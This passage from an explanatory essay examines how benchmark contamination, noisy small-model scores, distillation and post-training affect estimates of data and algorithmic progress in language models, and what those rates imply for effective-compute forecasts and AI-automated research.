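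Equal scores at equal compute also hide some progress, because developers trained many of the newer models, such as Llama 3 8B, on more text than is efficient for their size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B still closely matches Llama 2 70B at similar pretraining compute, with about a ninth of the parameters. The adjustment therefore shows that unequal practice can account for most of an apparent gain, but it does not show that training data stopped improving.

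### Leaked test questions

Benchmark leaks favour newer corpora. OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021, so a corpus from 2019 cannot contain its questions, whereas one from 2025 may contain many copies that people have posted online. Someone comparing the two on GSM8K could mistake a gain from memorised answers for the benefit of better data.

To measure the effect, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the problems without help from a language model. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, barely more than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test was not noticeably harder.

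Some models were less accurate on the new problems, by up to 8 per cent. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. But memorisation did not account for most of their scores. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6 per cent, and it still solved over half of the new problems.

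*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added between 0 and 3,162 copies of a competition mathematics test to the pretraining text of small models, the largest with 344 million parameters. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, models trained on the test scored no better than those that had never seen it. Models of this size therefore learned nothing from the leaked problems that they could use on other problems, though larger models might learn more from the solutions.

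Some recent leaks are much more extensive than the drops in 2024 suggest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks by letting each model keep writing after it had answered a question. Some then produced other questions from the same test, with the reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the HumanEval programming problems and 80 per cent of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, counting every reproduced question as wrong.

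| Model | Usual average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last, and its GSM8K score drops from 91 to 17 per cent. The adjustment is deliberately severe, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE might do much better on fresh problems, as Phi-2 did. The adjustment also misses any leaked question that a model remembers but does not write out.

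Such reversals may be unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared the performance of 47 released models on original and paraphrased questions. Leaks raised the scores of most models by similar amounts, so the ranking seldom changed. This is reassuring for choosing between current models, but less so for measuring progress over time. If leaks add 5 points to every model from 2025 and none to a model from 2019, the 2025 models are still ranked correctly, but their measured improvement over the 2019 model is 5 points too large.

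Leakage of test material into the training text seems to be a smaller problem for the data ablations, since removing overlaps with the tests made little or no difference in the experiments by Li and colleagues and by the Apple researchers. Leaks are harder to rule out in estimates based on released models whose developers keep the training text private.

### Small models and noisy scores

Benchmark scores can also mislead without tuning or leaks. Small models fail most hard questions whatever their training text, and their scores vary by chance. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how badly this affects the choice of a corpus. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last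 few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average.

Suppose models trained on several corpora score 40 on average, with the best scoring 45 and the worst 35. The signal is then 10/40. If a model's score typically moves by half a point between checkpoints near the end of training, the noise is 0.5/40 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. If the score moves by 5 points, the ratio is only 2, and a difference of a few points between two corpora could easily be luck.

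To test whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio matters in practice, Heineman and colleagues used the models from *DataDecide* to count how often the better of two corpora for small models was also better for billion-parameter models. The ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the two agreed, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

They then replaced accuracy with the loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "Charles Darwin", which is 14 bytes long. One small model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another gives it 1 in 100. Both may still give a wrong answer a higher probability and score zero, but the loss is 0.71 bits per byte for the first model and 0.47 for the second, so the improvement is visible. The table shows how this change affected several benchmarks. The last two columns give the percentage of pairs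 of corpora that models with 150 million parameters ranked in the same order as the billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, loss on answers | Correct order, usual score | Correct order, loss on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89 | 92 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74 | 95 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73 | 73 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46 | 77 |
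| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51 | 90 |

On GSM8K and Minerva MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, choosing a corpus by the small models' usual scores was no better than tossing a coin. A data ablation at that size could easily miss a large improvement in mathematical training text. The loss on correct answers showed differences that the scores missed, and across all the benchmarks, using it improved the choice of corpus in nine cases out of ten.

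Loss on the text of benchmark answers is a compromise between held-out loss and benchmark scores. Like held-out loss, it reflects small changes in probability. But it excludes unrelated text such as menus and advertisements, so an improvement in factual knowledge is easier to see. The Apple researchers used it as an intermediate step. They predicted the loss on each benchmark's answers from model size and training text, then converted that loss into accuracy.

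The loss on a correct answer does not account for the probability the model gives to wrong answers, so it can fall while the model's choices get worse, as in Schaeffer and Koyejo's analysis of the format and decision terms. Heineman and colleagues also use the same measure to rank corpora at both model sizes, so the 90 per cent for Minerva MATH measures how well small models predict which corpus gives large models a lower loss on the answers. That may not be the corpus that lets them solve more problems. The measure also does not protect against leaks or targeted filters, since a model that has memorised an answer will have a very low loss on it.

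### A two-point error on a flat curve

Noise does the most damage when an experimenter converts scores into compute. Suppose that, over the range that matters, a benchmark score rises by $s$ points for every tenfold increase in compute. If a new corpus raises the score by $\Delta$ points at a fixed budget, its compute-equivalent gain is

$$\text{gain} = 10^{\Delta/s}.$$

An error of $\varepsilon$ points in the score multiplies the estimated gain by $10^{\varepsilon/s}$, so the same error matters more when $s$ is small. In the following invented example, the new corpus has a true gain of 2 on each of three benchmarks, and the measured score is 2 points too high or too low.

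| Points per tenfold compute | True rise in score | Gain if measured 2 points too low | Gain if measured 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9.3 |

The experimenter reaches roughly the right conclusion either way on the steep curve, but on the flat one the same corpus might seem to more than double the compute required or to cut it by a factor of nine. Averaging such gains directly will also tend to overestimate the benefit, since the average of 0.4 and 9.3 is almost 5, while the true gain is 2. Averaging their logarithms avoids this.

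Selecting the best result makes the overestimate worse. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good corpora on the flat benchmark, and chance typically moves each score by 1 point. The highest score will, on average, be about 1.5 points above its true value, which converts into an apparent gain of about threefold. If the developer publishes only that result, readers will see an improvement where none exists. Training on the winning corpus again with a new random seed would expose most of the error.

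Real curves are often steeper than this. The C4 models of Li and colleagues gained about 9 points on CORE per tenfold increase in compute, so a two-point error would change a gain by a factor of about 1.7. Patel and Han reduced the noise by running at least three seeds for each point on their compute curves. But their method uses the first point at which the newer corpus's curve reaches the older corpus's score, which favours the newer corpus if chance makes its curve rise, dip and rise again.

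### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison of old and new corpora would start with tasks that the experimenters chose before seeing any results and that the corpus builders had not used. The Apple researchers met this condition for their filter aimed at 39 benchmarks, since they excluded the ten they would use for scoring and did not adjust the filter after seeing the results.

This condition is harder to meet for corpora that already exist, because their developers may have consulted any well-known benchmark. Writing new questions solves this but takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205, and they withheld the set to keep it out of future training text. An easier option is to score models on how well they compress newly published text, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) does. The paper cautions that a recent publication date does not guarantee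 a clean test, and the method also brings back the problem of deciding which text matters.

The tasks should cover a wide range of abilities, including some that the usual multiple-choice collections omit, such as programming. Since one filter's gain can be 10.4 on one benchmark and 1.8 on another, experimenters should report gains on each task as well as the average. They could also give every model the same practice with the format and report scores from before and after. A gain that remains after practice is more likely to reflect knowledge or skill. If it disappears, a developer could have produced the same gain in the older model with little effort.

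For small models, the tasks also need to be sensitive enough to show a difference. Experimenters can measure the loss on correct answers as well as accuracy, and repeat each run with several seeds. Dropping noisy questions can also help. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects ranked corpora more reliably than the full test. But tasks chosen this way are ones where the choice of corpus makes a large difference to the score, so a test made only of them could exaggerate the importance of data compared with the recipe.

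Much of this would not require new pretraining. If Patel and Han kept their trained models, someone could test them on fresh questions, measure their loss on correct answers, and see how much of the 12× remains.

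## Estimates from released models, and the forecasts that use them

Patel and Han's models are far smaller than the ones forecasters care about. To estimate progress at larger scales, researchers use models that developers have released. For each model they need a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a benchmark score. Developers often keep the compute secret, and few benchmarks stay informative for long, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. The estimates are therefore based on few models and have very wide uncertainty intervals.

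### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler method fixes a level of performance and looks for models that reached it with less and less compute. If one model needed compute $F_1$ and another, released $t$ years later, needed only $F_2$, then

$$\text{gain per year} = \left(\frac{F_1}{F_2}\right)^{1/t}.$$

A fall from $10^{25}$ to $10^{23}$ operations in two years, for example, is a gain of 10× a year. With more than two models, researchers fit a line to the logarithm of compute over time. The method can give absurd results when releases are close together. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the yearly gain would be $5^{12}$×, or about 240 million×.

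The estimate also depends on the performance threshold chosen. In earlier work on image recognition, Epoch AI noted that better algorithms seem to matter little when the threshold is easy, because early models could have reached it with somewhat more compute. But algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress if the threshold is so hard that early models could not have reached it with any realistic amount of compute.

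The other method fits an equation to all the models at once. In its simplest form,

$$C = k \ln F + q,$$

where $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ is its training compute, $k$ is the effect of compute on capability and $q$ is the quality of everything else, including the data. If $q$ rises by $\Delta q$ in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta q/k}$.

### Benchmark-based estimates

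To follow capability over several years, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big),$$

where $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models. A model that took only easy tests can share a scale with one that took only hard tests, as long as enough other models took some of both.

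They then estimated $k$ from models that had the same recipe and data but differed in compute. Only three families had enough published results, all of them generations of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, $q$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6×.

This figure depends heavily on the choice of model family. Llama and Llama 2 give 5× and 4×, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, because its $k$ is only 0.12. A lower $k$ raises the estimate because compute explains less of the observed improvement, which leaves more for $q$, and because each unit of $q$ is worth more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the intervals run from 1× to 50×.

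The same researchers tried several alternatives. Estimating $k$ from all models instead of single families gives 2.7× a year, which is probably too low. Later models had both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the benefit of those methods. Finding the least compute used at each level of capability gives a median of 10×, and a regression on compute and date together gives 20×.

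Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used the least-compute method. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a line at each of twelve capability levels to models released between 2023 and 2025. The median gain was 16× a year. An average weighted towards the levels he trusted most was 57×, which the title rounds to 60×. His overall estimate, which also considers other studies, is 20×, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

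The gains at individual levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000×. The line for the 30,000× level starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less estimated compute. A critic suspected that the high rates were due to Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which both used a great deal of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted figure fell to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim.

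A more persistent problem is that the method selects the models with the lowest compute at each level. If someone underestimates a model's compute, that model is likely to set the trend, while overestimates usually have no effect. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year because a few database entries were wrong.

Epoch AI also compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and the open model gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's other non-reasoning models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match that score. The result is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, or about 30× to 3,000× over five years.

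| Estimate | Measure of performance | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | perplexity | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, $k$ from Llama families | 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same, $k$ from all models | 38 benchmarks | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| The same, least compute at each level | 38 benchmarks | 10× | 2–400× |
| The same, regression on compute and date | 38 benchmarks | 20× | 7–40× |
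| Scher, median of twelve levels | ten benchmarks | 16× | 2–30,000× |
| gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 | MMLU | 2–5× | |

The ranges for the two least-compute estimates show the spread between levels and are not statistical intervals. Most of the benchmark-based figures are higher than the loss-based estimate of 3×, but all of them lie within its interval.

### What besides the metric could explain the difference

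If better data has a benefit that perplexity doesn't capture, the benchmark-based estimates would be higher, but several other differences between the studies could have the same effect.

One is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, a gain of over 30×. But DistilBERT depended on a trained teacher, and training both models took 103 per cent of the teacher's compute. Estimates from released models usually count only the final training run, so they leave out the compute used to train the teacher and to generate synthetic training text.

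Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to avoid this by excluding distilled models. Including them lowered the estimate from 6× to 5×, so known distillation does not explain the high rates. But developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, and some of the remaining models may also be distilled. Scher includes distilled models because he wants to measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly other developers become able to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. They may well use the earlier model to do so. Progress at the frontier, where no better model exists to learn from, may be slower.

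Post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions or reason through a problem before answering, may matter even more. The loss-based study by Ho and colleagues deliberately excludes it, whereas benchmark scores of released models include its benefits. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained roughly 10× on hard science and mathematics benchmarks. A single gain of that size, spread over a two-year study, adds a factor of 3.2 per year. If it multiplied with the loss-based 3×, the combined rate would be about 10× per year, with no contribution from the choice of metric.

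Reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to use. Scher compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later. The newer model performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but it reasons before answering and uses many more tokens, so it costs more to run despite being smaller. Reasoning explains only part of the improvement, because the two base models were close in capability before post-training.

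The studies also cover different years. The loss-based trend runs from 2012 to 2023, while most of the models in the benchmark-based studies came out in 2023 or later. On the combined capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the leading models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year after it. Some of that acceleration may be chance, since their method also detected accelerations in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none. If progress did speed up, a study of later years would find a higher rate with any metric.

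Tuning to benchmarks could also inflate the estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report results on with benchmarks they don't. Models were 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. If developers had gained those 0.12 units over two years, subtracting them would cut the yearly gain from 6× to about 4×. The comparison would miss any practice that raises scores on both groups, such as training on questions in the usual test formats.

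Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a problem that affects both loss-based and benchmark-based studies. Researchers cannot observe everything that makes one developer's methods better than another's, and these hidden differences may be related to how much compute each developer uses. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to an index and that better methods add 5 points a year, so the true gain from better methods is $10^{5/10}$, or 3.2×, a year. Suppose too that every developer's compute grows tenfold a year, so scores rise by 15 points a year, and that a rich developer always uses ten times as much compute as a poor one.

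If the rich developer's methods are also worth 2 points more, its model scores 12 points higher. A researcher who attributes the whole gap to compute will conclude that a tenfold increase is worth 12 points. That leaves only 3 of the yearly 15 points for better methods, so the estimated gain is $10^{3/12}$, or 1.8×. If the poor developer's methods are worth 2 points more instead, the gap is only 8 points, which leaves 7 for methods and gives an estimate of $10^{7/8}$, or 7.5×, even though the true rate is the same in both cases.

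In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, lead author on both the loss-based study and *A Rosetta Stone*, accepts the criticism and says the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the loss-based study estimated. Estimating $k$ within a single model family avoids part of the problem, because one developer makes all the models in a family using the same methods.

None of these studies scored the same models by both loss and benchmarks, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the metric. Patel and Han also used benchmarks, but without distillation or post-training, and found a joint gain of only 1.57× a year, which suggests that the metric alone does not produce a high rate. Post-training, distillation and the later period could account for the whole difference between 3× and 10×. The high estimates from released models are therefore weak evidence that loss understates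 the benefit of better data.

### How much of the progress is data progress

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress. Forecasters usually credit algorithms with any progress that compute does not explain, and he proposed treating data as a third factor. His main example was Qwen3, which has almost the same network design and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributed most of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks that people test models on. He also pointed to the Phi models, which perform well for their small size, and to Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data and each had revenue of about a billion dollars.

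Millidge speculated that Llama 2 might still be better than Qwen3 at predicting spam or old forum posts, a skill nobody wants from a model. If so, perplexity on such text would not show Qwen3's improvement over Llama 2.

The evidence is only suggestive, and Millidge presented it as an impression from working in the field. Qwen3 was trained on more text than Llama 2, so some of its advantage comes from extra compute. The revenue of data companies shows that developers expect data to be valuable, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new recipes on old and new data. Patel and Han later did essentially this on a small scale.

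Ho (2026) agrees that better data, especially synthetic data and distillation, probably accounts for most of the gain. DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year the two should differ in efficiency by a factor of nearly a million, yet their designs are fairly similar. Capabilities had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent innovations do. But Ho is not sure this explanation fits the numbers, because studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found fast progress. He also thinks scale-dependent innovations play an important role. His best guess for all software progress, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×.

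Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, splits progress into five categories:

- improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as the network and the optimizer
- methods that make long contexts practical
- adjustments to particular hardware and training setups
- better data, including distillation
- changes such as reasoning and image input, which he does not think can be measured as efficiency

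He guesses that the core algorithm has improved by less than 10× since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the correction to Chinchilla scaling. He thinks better data raises benchmark scores and usefulness but hardly affects perplexity on a fixed corpus, so he treats the loss-based trend as an estimate that leaves out gains from better data.

To check his account, Byrnes suggested a possible split of the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 with nanochat: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the core algorithm, 2.5× from adjustments to the setup and 8× from better data. On a logarithmic scale, data would then account for about 45 per cent of the gain that did not come from hardware. He did not derive these factors from experiments, and he says he has no experience of training language models, so the split shows only that his account can fit the total.

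His claim about perplexity is too strong, because new training text that resembles the test set can lower perplexity greatly, as Wikipedia did for WikiText.

Commenters also questioned the categories. One argued that reasoning does count as efficiency, since a small model that reasons can match a larger one that does not. The same commenter added that synthetic data comes from better algorithms, and that the practice problems developers use to train reasoning would be useless without the training method. If two improvements work only together, no experiment can determine how much of the gain belongs to each. Patel and Han's results present a similar difficulty, since data's share of the joint gain depended on whether the corpus or the recipe changed first.

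Another commenter thought Byrnes had underestimated the contribution of algorithms, because Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of innovations and the field had produced more than 40. One of the researchers replied that many of these came after mid-2023, the end of the period they studied. The commenter also cited Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model. It matches the HellaSwag scores of the 2023 Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models with about a tenth of the compute, and without distillation or training text aimed at the benchmark.

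Byrnes answered that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books. This seems plausible, because the two later model families were trained on the Pile, which also led to low scores in Patel and Han's experiments. But DeepMind may also have had a better recipe, and comparing finished models cannot separate the two explanations. The more efficient model is also two years older, which shows that a model's date can be a misleading measure of quality.

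### Effective compute

Forecasters use these rates to calculate effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference year. A developer who uses the same number of training operations as in the reference year, but methods and data that are 10 times as efficient, has 10 times the effective compute. Small differences between yearly rates compound quickly. The table shows what happens to a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train at the start.

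| Progress per year | Effective compute after three years, with the same hardware | Operations needed for the original model after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 3.9× | $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 3× | 27× | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 10× | 1,000× | $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ |

A developer gets the 27-fold improvement in three years at 3× a year, but in about 17 months at 10×, so the assumed rate can change a forecast considerably. Epoch AI mentions a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which originally put the median date for artificial general intelligence around 2050, and a criticism that this was over a decade too late because she had underestimated software progress. Cotra had lowered her assumed rate partly because models can improve on benchmarks without improving as much at other work.

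The right rate also depends on the question. Forecasting when a small company could copy today's best model requires the catch-up rate, including distillation, while forecasting the best model of 2029 requires the rate at the frontier.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to $10^{24}$ operations. After three years of algorithmic progress at 3× per year, a run at the limit would produce a model equivalent to one that takes $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations today. At 10× per year, the equivalent would be $10^{27}$. Catch-up estimates probably overstate how quickly models trained at the limit would improve, because if the limit applied to everyone, nobody could train new, larger models for smaller ones to learn from.

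### Returns to research effort

The rate of progress also affects whether AI systems that do AI research would set off a rapid acceleration. Economic models of this feedback loop depend on the returns to research effort, $r$. If $R$ is all the research done so far and $S$ is the efficiency of the software,

$$S \propto R^{\,r}.$$

Doubling the total research effort therefore multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling efficiency doubles the research they do per year. Each doubling of $R$ then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. With $r = 2$, each takes half as long as the last, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. With $r = 0.5$, each takes 1.4 times as long, so the feedback loop gradually weakens. The threshold between the two outcomes is $r = 1$, and published estimates fall on both sides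 of it.

Researchers estimate $r$ by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. The next table assumes that total research effort has tripled each year, an invented figure that makes $r$ equal 1 at the loss-based rate.

| Assumed progress per year | Estimated $r$ |
|---|---|
| 1.24× (recipes alone, Patel and Han) | 0.2 |
| 1.57× (recipes and data, Patel and Han) | 0.4 |
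| 3× (loss-based trend) | 1.0 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2.1 |

Ho notes that earlier estimates of $r$ assumed a rate of 3× a year and says that using 10× instead should raise them several-fold. By this definition, the increase is about 2.1-fold, which would still raise an estimate of 0.6 to nearly 1.3. But 10× may be a recent rate due largely to post-training, and any estimate that uses it has to use research effort from the same years.

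Scale-dependence has the opposite effect, because part of the measured progress then comes from building bigger data centres, and researchers with a fixed number of chips could not repeat that part. Forethought illustrates this with extrapolations by Gundlach and colleagues. From 2017 to 2025, while training runs were growing, efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant $10^{18}$ operations, it would have risen by a factor of only 155, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that came from the switch to Transformers.

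The slower rate would roughly halve $r$, almost cancelling the increase from assuming 10× a year. This is partly a coincidence, because the 155× figure applies to one small amount of compute and excludes post-training. Ho also finds the net effect unclear, although he now considers a software-driven explosion less likely than he did before examining the evidence.

Forethought suggests that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Some innovations may be worthless below a certain scale, so each increase in compute would give researchers new ones to find. Mixture-of-experts models may be an example. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of 2×, but one other study estimates 7× at $10^{22}$ operations and another estimates 20× at $10^{20}$, and both found that the gain grows with compute. If developers automated research only after another large increase in compute, the AI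 systems might find many improvements that researchers today could not test. The past rate of improvement at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to the future rate.

### Whether AI systems could speed up data work

If most progress comes from data, whether progress can accelerate depends on who or what produces the data. In the table above, recipes alone give an $r$ of only 0.2, assuming that effort on recipes grew as fast as overall research effort. Automating research on networks and optimizers would then achieve little unless AI systems could also improve the data.

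AI systems already do some of this work. FineWeb-Edu's developers used a language model to identify educational pages, and the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used one to rephrase training text. For programming and mathematics, a developer can have a model attempt problems, check the answers automatically and train it on the successful attempts. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself. Ho thinks building better practice environments for models might even be enough for an explosion, though he does not know how far this could go.

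The opposing view is that useful data is scarce and that people have to supply much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments, and much of that money pays doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. These experts would not write faster if AI systems took over research on optimizers. Millidge took this dependence on experts as a reason to expect general AI somewhat later, since covering every human skill this way would be slow and expensive. Distillation would not remove the limit at the frontier, because it mainly helps a smaller model catch up with a larger one that already exists.

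Filtering may also help less as compute grows. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering helps with small amounts of compute but that using all the text works best with enough compute. An AI system that became extremely good at selecting web pages might therefore add little to the largest training runs.

A shortage of human data would slow an acceleration but might not prevent it. Suppose data and algorithms each contribute 3× a year, for a total of 9×, and automation doubles the speed of work on algorithms alone. The total rises to 27× a year. If work on data also doubled in speed, the total would be 81×. This assumes that the two gains multiply and that neither depends on the other. If new training methods need new kinds of problems to learn from, as reasoning did, a slow supply of data would hold back algorithms as well.
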